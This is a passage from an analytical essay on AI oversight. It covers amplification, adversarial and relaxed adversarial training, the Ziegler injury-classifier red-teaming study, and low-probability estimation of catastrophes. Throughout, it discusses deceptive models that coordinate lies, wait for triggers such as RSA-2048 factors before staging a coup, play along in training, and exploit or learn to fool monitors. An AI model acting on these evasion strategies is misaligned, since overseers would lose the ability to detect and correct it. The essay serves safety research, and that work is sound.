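Breaking a task into small pieces makes the team less competent. Someone who has learned to translate French from thousands of examples may be unable to explain how they do it, and can translate a sentence only by reading all of it. If no team member sees the whole sentence, the translation will be worse. Christiano accepted that after enough rounds of this process, the team might know no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He hoped it could still learn to use outside sources well, including human translators.

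An experienced engineer who looks at a drawing and senses that something is wrong has the same kind of knowledge. A low-bandwidth team would lose that knowledge, along with the context that might lead a reader to compare the pump's speed with the pipe's natural frequency. Limiting bandwidth to protect the team from manipulation therefore makes the team worse at finding dangers that no single part reveals.

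Christiano had some evidence that a team can recover part of what it loses. He played three rounds of a recursive debate about what an image shows, in which the judge could settle the final dispute by looking at a single pixel. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily. But that debater could see the whole image and knew what to argue for, whereas a team judging M's design may not know that there is anything to find.

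An overseer that can receive only 10⁸ different messages could in principle be replaced by a table that lists one answer for each. The low-bandwidth version therefore works only if consulting such a table enough times could produce a competent judgement about a dam. Experiments in which people read whole passages, such as the book summaries described earlier, provide little evidence that it could.

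### What "trusted" has to mean

A might also mislead H deliberately. Christiano's argument for reliability amplification assumes that agents behave destructively only rarely and independently of one another. He imagined having an irresistible urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. If A had the same fault, a team that does 156 hours of work on each design would include a destructive copy about once in 150,000 designs, and the other copies could outvote it. But if A is a deceptive model, every copy is deceptive. The copies would not need to communicate, because each could work out when the others would lie.

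H could check some of the answers independently. If one of the 780 answers below H is a lie and H checks ten at random, H has a 1.3% chance of checking the lie. Across a hundred designs with one lie each, the chance of checking at least one lie rises to about 72%. H would therefore probably catch an assistant that lies routinely, provided H can recognise a false answer, but would almost certainly miss one that lies only about the one design that matters.

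Developers therefore need reasons to trust A in rare situations as well as ordinary ones, including situations that M creates. Even a model that is not trying to deceive anyone will give H a false answer if a passage in M's design misleads it. Good behaviour on questions written by the developers is only weak evidence of how A will behave on material written by a more capable system.

Trustworthy copies can also go wrong together because of the questions they ask. In Christiano's example, a group asks what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which action is best by that description. Each step seems harmless, but the group is now choosing actions by a description that could be wrong. A detector would make a similar error if it listed everything H considers a disaster and then checked designs only against that list. Christiano thought the person in charge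 would have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause such problems, and that researchers did not yet understand this well enough.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, made a broader case against relying on assistants in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most alignment proposals use assistant models to train or check a main system. FAR.AI argued that an opponent with moderate resources could exploit any machine learning system of the time, so the main system would probably learn to exploit its assistants. The risk depends on whether the main system can do this and whether its training gives it a reason to.

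FAR.AI's strongest evidence came from the board game Go, where its researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Letting KataGo look further ahead made it harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. KataGo uses search to improve on its initial choice of moves, much as AlphaGo Zero does, and this process is the usual analogy for amplification. The result suggests that a team can become far more capable than its members while keeping a weakness that a less capable opponent can exploit.

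*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rated the risk as high for debate and similar methods, and as medium for iterated amplification by imitation. A model trained to copy the team is not rewarded for tricking it, but is well placed to exploit the team's weaknesses because both are built from the same model. One bad answer could also "infect" the rest of the tree. These ratings were subjective and apply to a loop that produces the main system itself. A separate detector whose verdicts are used to reward M would be closer to the high-risk group, because M would be rewarded for fooling it.

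Later experiments have mostly supported the warning, though none has tested it on a full amplification loop. In Guan and Hou's 2026 test of prover-estimator debate, models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator. A model could also write more like its judge to exploit the bias that Goel and colleagues found. The results of Engels and colleagues are mixed, because stronger models were harder to oversee overall but no better at getting a working backdoor past the judge.

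FAR.AI put the chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society at 20%, and the chance of never solving it at 35%. It therefore favoured research on methods that work even when the helpers are vulnerable. A detector that developers use only to test M partly fits that description, since it can still be useful even if M fools it most of the time. Training also doesn't optimise M against it. But some of that protection disappears whenever developers use the results to decide which version of M to keep.

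## Training and testing a model against the detector

C makes M safer only if developers act on its verdicts, and the most direct way to do that is to train M on them. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano describes a way to "harden" a learning system with the help of an oracle, which here is C. Before each real episode, developers do the following:

1. Run M in every possible environment and record a transcript of each run.
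2. If C judges a transcript catastrophic, add it to M's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. If C finds no catastrophic transcript, let M act in the real world.

Ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1, so a reward of −1 makes a catastrophe worse than failing completely at the task. The search has to start again after each correction because a change that fixes M's behaviour in one environment may make it worse in another. Christiano notes that the process must eventually end if M is a competent learner. The number of corrections is at most the time M needs to learn the best policy that never causes a catastrophe, plus the number of episodes.

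The search in step 1 is impossible in practice. Even if an environment consisted only of a 100-word project description drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be 10⁴⁰⁰ possible descriptions. A longer description or a second exchange with the user would multiply that number.

A commenter on Christiano's proposal doubted that developers need to target catastrophes, because even a fairly weak AI that was willing to let people correct it would know enough to avoid them in practice. That may be true, but developers would first have to know that M was such an AI. Good behaviour in training doesn't establish this. As Ziegler explained on AXRP, even with a perfect training signal, a system can play along perfectly during training and then fail.

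### An adversary in place of exhaustive search

Christiano replaces the search with a second AI, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment. M and the adversary take turns, and the adversary wins if C judges the transcript catastrophic. When the adversary wins, the transcript goes into M's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with a reward of +1. When the adversary loses, it gets a reward of −1. M acts in the real world only after the adversary has lost N games in a row. This is a form of *adversarial training*, which means searching for inputs on which a model behaves badly and training the model on them.

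A long run of losses is less reassuring if the adversary is weak. It can also be due to luck, since an adversary that wins one game in a thousand has a 37% chance of losing a thousand in a row. Raising N reduces the role of luck but doesn't test the model on inputs the adversary would never try. Christiano hoped for an adversary so good that if it could not produce a catastrophe, the real world could not either. He saw serious problems with the approach and did not think it could work by itself, but thought developers could combine it with other techniques.

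C's mistakes affect the training of both M and the adversary. When C misses a catastrophe, M receives no correction and the adversary loses a point for having found it, so the adversary learns to search elsewhere and the blind spot remains. When C raises a false alarm, the adversary gains a point and learns to produce more inputs of the same kind, which fills M's training data with harmless decisions labelled as catastrophes. A detector that rarely raises false alarms on ordinary inputs could raise them constantly on inputs from an adversary that has learned to trigger them.

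### Hardening a filter against descriptions of injury

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues tried adversarial training on a task that people could judge easily. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. The researchers wanted to harden a classifier that had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. People served as the oracle, and a "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through.

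The first version of the classifier learned from 166,210 labelled extracts, mostly from fan fiction. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and trained it on the results. In the first round, contractors wrote examples by hand, and in the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much each lowered the score.

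The researchers also set a very cautious threshold, rejecting any continuation that the classifier rated as more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. This removed about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but raters liked the remaining ones as much as unfiltered ones, because the language model could always propose another sentence. But a filter with so many false alarms could not distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one.

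Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The failures they found also became milder. In one story that fooled the original classifier, a character loses his only remaining hand. In one of the worst examples that fooled the final classifier, a character reaches the afterlife and sees her father there, which implies that he has died.

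However, adversarial training did not visibly improve the classifier on ordinary inputs. The researchers collected 100,033 new extracts and had people label each one at least twice. Of the 2,447 extracts that contained an injury, every version of the classifier missed two or three, including the version with no adversarial training. A difference of one extract is too small to rank the classifiers.

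The classifier still made gross errors. After publication, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and wrote a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, below the threshold. The team then said that its first announcement had been too positive and that it had not produced a robust classifier.

The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. For a catastrophe detector, this would be worse than no gain. If M learns to recognise the adversary's inputs and behaves well only on those, the adversary will keep failing to make M misbehave, even though M is as dangerous as before.

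The researchers thought that retraining the classifier more often would have forced the contractors to keep finding new kinds of attack. They also wanted a task in which only a capable model could cause a catastrophe. Their small classifier often failed because it did not understand a sentence, but the worrying failures in a powerful model involve things it understands well.

A later proposal, *Latent Adversarial Training*, does not require finding inputs that trigger the bad behaviour. The adversary changes the numbers inside M while it processes an input, to find a change that leads to a harmful output. Developers then train M to behave well despite the change. If some internal pattern represents M's belief that it is no longer under test, the adversary might switch that pattern on without having to write a convincing imitation of the real world. However, some of these internal changes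 may not correspond to any input M could receive, so part of the training would prepare M for situations it cannot encounter. C must still recognise the output as harmful.

### Describing a situation instead of producing it

*Relaxed adversarial training* makes the adversary's job easier in another way, by requiring it only to describe a class of inputs on which M would behave unacceptably. The overseer, an amplified team, then judges how likely M is to behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description. Hubinger develops this idea of Christiano's in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where he calls such a description a *pseudo-input*.

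"Unacceptable" has a narrow meaning here that excludes honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful. The standard must be strict enough that people would be happy with any model that always met it and did well on average, but lenient enough that meeting it would not make training much harder. ARC's two requirements for C strike the same balance.

Christiano wanted to restrict the descriptions that the adversary could use. "An input that contains this phrase" would be legitimate, but "an input that would make M want to kill everyone" would not, because M could never rule out every such input. Hubinger replaced the restriction with a probability. If α is a description, M's penalty is roughly the largest value, over all α, of

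P(an input fits α) × P(M acts unacceptably, given that the input fits α).

Suppose α is "a flood arrives while a sensor is broken". If the overseer gives this a one in ten thousand chance while M is in use, and thinks M would then leave the gates shut half the time, the penalty is one in twenty thousand. A description like "an input that makes M want to kill everyone" can now be allowed, because the overseer will give it a low probability if M is safe.

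The method might also work on a model that waits to see the factors of RSA-2048 before staging a coup. Although the adversary can't write down the factors, it can describe "an input that contains them". If the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will publish the factors while M is in use, and is sure that M would then stage a coup, the penalty is 1%, which is a much stronger training signal than an adversary could provide by trying to guess the factors.

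But the overseer has to predict what M would do on an input that nobody can show it. Hubinger also considers triggers that are harder to think of, such as a condition that might have no satisfying input. His overseer is an amplified version of M, so it should at least have all of M's information about triggers. When M is untrusted, the detector has to rely on a separate trusted assistant, and the team may never think of M's trigger.

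### What the overseer would have to see inside M

Since the overseer cannot run M on the described inputs, it must predict M's behaviour from M's internal workings. Hubinger lists the information that would help:

- the facts about the world that M relies on, including any that its output does not reveal;
- the considerations that most affect its decisions;
- how it would behave in situations that nobody can reproduce;
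- what it is looking for, if it searches through possible plans.

He sums up the requirement in terms of Christiano's ascription universality: the overseer must know more about M than M does.

An overseer that cannot understand M should be very uncertain about it, and M is penalized for that uncertainty. A dangerous model therefore cannot escape the penalty by being impossible to understand. It would have to convince the overseer that it would never misbehave, which should be difficult if the overseer's tools are good.

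The same rule penalizes a safe model that nobody can interpret. Hubinger thought the most critical condition was that developers could find, without much difficulty, a model that is competitive, safe and transparent enough for the overseer to verify its safety. Developers could inspect M after training, reward it for being easy to inspect, or build it from separate parts for its knowledge, its planning and its goal. If no such technique works, he saw little chance for the approach as he had presented it.

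Reading M's present intentions would not be enough either, because a model with no plan to deceive anyone may form one if it has longer to think or learns more about its situation. The overseer would also have to rule out M forming such a plan later.

### Estimating rates too small to sample

Developers could try to avoid these problems by testing M on a great many inputs, but a clean record proves less than it seems to. Hubinger considers a model that behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability at every step, and assumes that before training every value of that probability is equally likely. If the model behaves acceptably for n training steps, the chance that it misbehaves at least once over the next m steps is

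m / (n + m + 1).

After a million clean steps, the risk is about 1% over the next ten thousand steps and 99.9% over the next billion. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, since there may be good reasons to expect random misbehaviour to be rarer. But the formula also assumes that real inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, and a deceptive model would look for any difference between them.

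*Low probability estimation* tries to find the rate of catastrophes without waiting to see one. The quantity is

P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x comes from an input distribution D.

Suppose developers can run M and C on at most 10,000 inputs. If they see no catastrophes, they cannot tell from the sample whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion.

One attraction of the approach is that the rate can be an exact mathematical quantity. If C and M are programs and D is the output of a third program fed with random numbers, the rate is as definite as the hundredth digit of π, although much harder to calculate. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024) shows how to define such a rate for the event that M writes faulty code. The event can be defined as GPT-4 answering "yes" when asked whether the code contains bugs.

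An amplified team that includes a person can't be analysed mathematically, because nobody has a formula for H's verdict. A distilled model that imitates the team could be, in principle, so distillation makes this analysis possible as well as reducing the resources needed to run the judge. The resulting number describes how often the distilled model would object, which may differ from how often M would cause a catastrophe because the distilled model can make mistakes.

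### Importance sampling and extrapolation

*Importance sampling* makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Developers draw inputs from a new distribution, q, that favours those likely to cause the event, and weight each input by how much less likely it was under the original distribution, p. (These are distributions over inputs, so q here is not the slip rate used earlier.) The identity behind the method is

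Pₚ(C(M(x)) = 1) = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) × C(M(x))].

Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance under p, and every input that causes it is 10,000 times as likely under q. Among 10,000 inputs drawn from q, about a hundred will cause the event. Each counts as a ten-thousandth of an occurrence, so the estimated rate under p is one in a million.

This works only if developers can find inputs that cause the event. *Activation extrapolation* is an attempt to estimate the event's probability without such inputs. Suppose M leaves the gates shut only when two internal signals are both strong, and each is strong for one input in a thousand. Developers could see each signal strong many times without ever seeing both strong at once. If they assume the signals are independent, they can multiply the two rates and estimate that M leaves the gates shut for one input in a million.

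ARC tested a more sophisticated version that records the model's internal state just before the final step for many ordinary inputs, splits each state into two parts, and combines the first part of every state with the second part of every other. This turns 65,000 real states into over four billion artificial ones. The method estimates the probability of the rare output as the share of these artificial states that would lead to it.

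The test used language models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any current product. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next word or symbol, at true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers found these rates by brute force, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model. Over eight kinds of input, two versions of importance sampling gave better estimates than ARC's extrapolation method. The extrapolation method did better than a simple method that fitted a bell curve, which was hardly better than always giving the same answer.

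ARC still prefers extrapolation for the long run because some events have triggers that no search will find. Its example is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Finding a text that produces a chosen string is impractical, but anyone can estimate the probability of that string by treating the output as random. A deceptive model's trigger might be equally hard to find. However, the experiment included no such event, so it gives no evidence that ARC's extrapolation method would succeed where importance sampling fails.

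In his 2025 talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC presented a more recent theoretical goal, the "matching sampling principle". Roughly, a method that reasons from a network's structure should estimate its behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. The principle offers a formal standard for understanding a network. Matching ordinary sampling would not be enough for a detector, because sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero for an event as rare as one in a trillion.

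Angell and colleagues instead improved importance sampling for larger language models, in work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They created unsafe versions of the model they wanted to test, sampled harmful answers from these, and corrected for the difference between the unsafe versions and the original. Their estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate a harm rate of around one in ten thousand.

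Angell and colleagues address a different question from ARC's. A language model can give many answers to the same request, and they estimate how often its answer to a given request would be harmful. Their method does not find the requests that would trigger a hidden plan. The rates they estimate are also far from those that matter for a detector. At one catastrophe per billion outputs, even a twentyfold reduction in sampling would leave 50 million samples for each expected catastrophe. And if a deceptive M misbehaves in a way its developers have not imagined, the unsafe version used to make the estimate may rarely produce that behaviour, which makes the estimate unreliable.

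### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher whose essay *Low Probability Estimation* discusses the RSA-2048 trigger, doubts that ARC's approach will work. He calls the 2024 experiment a negative result for ARC's own methods. ARC's other result at the time was a theorem about a toy problem. Matolcsi, who thought he had done most of the work on it, wrote that the discussion section should make readers very sceptical that the theorem applies to anything real.

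One of his objections is about realistic inputs. Suppose M behaves catastrophically when a message is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property occurs in two of every 10,000 messages. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together in about eight of every trillion messages. But untrue messages may well be unkind more often than others, and even a modest correlation could change that figure enormously. The correlation depends on the people who write the messages, so no analysis of M is guaranteed to reveal it.

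According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that the estimate only needs to be as good as M's own knowledge. If M has learned the link between the properties, the method should find it inside M, and if M hasn't, it cannot plan around the link. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but points out that it means giving up on predicting accidental failures, because M usually has no knowledge of how often they will happen. He also couldn't explain what "knowledge" meant here, despite spending a year at ARC trying to understand it. If it means the probability that a scheming M uses when it plans, extracting it is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

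Developers can avoid the need for a realistic distribution by using the estimate only as a training signal. An attacker then proposes distributions on which M looks dangerous, and training lowers the estimate on each. This is another form of relaxed adversarial training. Matolcsi considers it promising and thinks researchers could test it with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. But he expects the attacker's job to be very hard, because the attacker would have to describe a whole range of realistic situations in which M might misbehave, without being able to point to one in which M does.

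The RSA-2048 trigger defeats even a perfect C. It also defeats training on the estimate, which is so small that reducing it would leave M's plan unchanged. ARC hopes for more sophisticated estimation, and Matolcsi also mentions the option of relying entirely on mechanistic anomaly detection, which does not have this particular weakness. Hubinger's method gives the trigger a reasonable probability by describing it, but requires the overseer to make a prediction that nobody knows how to make.

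Matolcsi also objects that an AI's behaviour in real use depends on more than its own computation. If M can search the web or talk to people, the chance of a catastrophe depends on what it finds and how they answer. The same applies to C, because ARC's examiner was supposed to run experiments, and an experiment on real concrete or with real operators has no formal definition. Developers could replace the world with a program that imitates it, but that program would have learned from real data, so an explanation of M's behaviour would also have to account for the patterns in the imitation.

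Even the closed version looks hopeless to him in some cases. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random English words and trying to estimate the probability that it writes at least a hundred words ending in a death threat. So many unlikely stories could end that way that he can't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. ARC again answers that it needs only the information contained in the model, not a precise figure. A researcher there agreed that the wider programme was daunting but still thought it a promising target, and said the priority was to find concrete points of disagreement and test them.

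These objections matter most if the estimate is meant as a safety guarantee, and less if developers only want to know which of two models is more worrying or to find failures that ordinary attacks miss. But if developers train a model to lower the estimate, the estimate has to stay accurate during that training.

### How M can satisfy C without becoming safe

Training favours whatever scores well, and an output can score well because it is safe or because C fails to see the danger. Suppose a safe spillway design earns M a reward of 0.8. A dangerous design is cheaper and earns 0.9 if C passes it and −1 if C catches it. With a catch rate of r, the dangerous design earns on average

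0.9 × (1 − r) − r = 0.9 − 1.9r.

This is below 0.8 only if r is above 1/19, or about 5%. If C catches one dangerous design in a thousand, the average is about 0.898, and training pushes M towards the dangerous design. So a catch rate that could be enough to expose a deceptive model in testing can be far too low to train a good one. Developers could increase the penalty to about 100 points, but then M would also lose that many points for every false alarm.

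M doesn't need to intend any of this, just as the Road Runner agent needed only trial and error to get around its Blocker. People can correct C's mistakes as they discover them, but FAR.AI warned in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that the main system may find new mistakes faster, or learn to trick the people as well.

Training against an estimated rate adds another way to fail, because M can change in a way that makes the estimate wrong. In the earlier example, two internal signals are each strong for one input in a thousand and independent of each other, so both the estimate and the true rate are one in a million. Suppose that after training, each signal is strong for only one input in two thousand, but the two are always strong together. A method that still assumes independence now gives an estimate of one in four million, while the true rate has risen 500-fold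 to one in two thousand. ARC's version would detect this particular change because it chooses parts that are uncorrelated in its samples, but those parts can still coincide in cases too rare to appear in the samples.

Developers therefore can't tell from a falling number of flags whether M has become safer or C has become worse at catching its dangerous designs. To find out, they could have experts make some of the newest M's designs dangerous at each stage of training, and check whether C still catches the altered ones. If C catches a smaller share of these while also flagging fewer of M's own designs, M's style has changed in a way that makes dangers harder for C to detect. However, the test covers only dangers that the experts know how to build, and M may have moved towards others.
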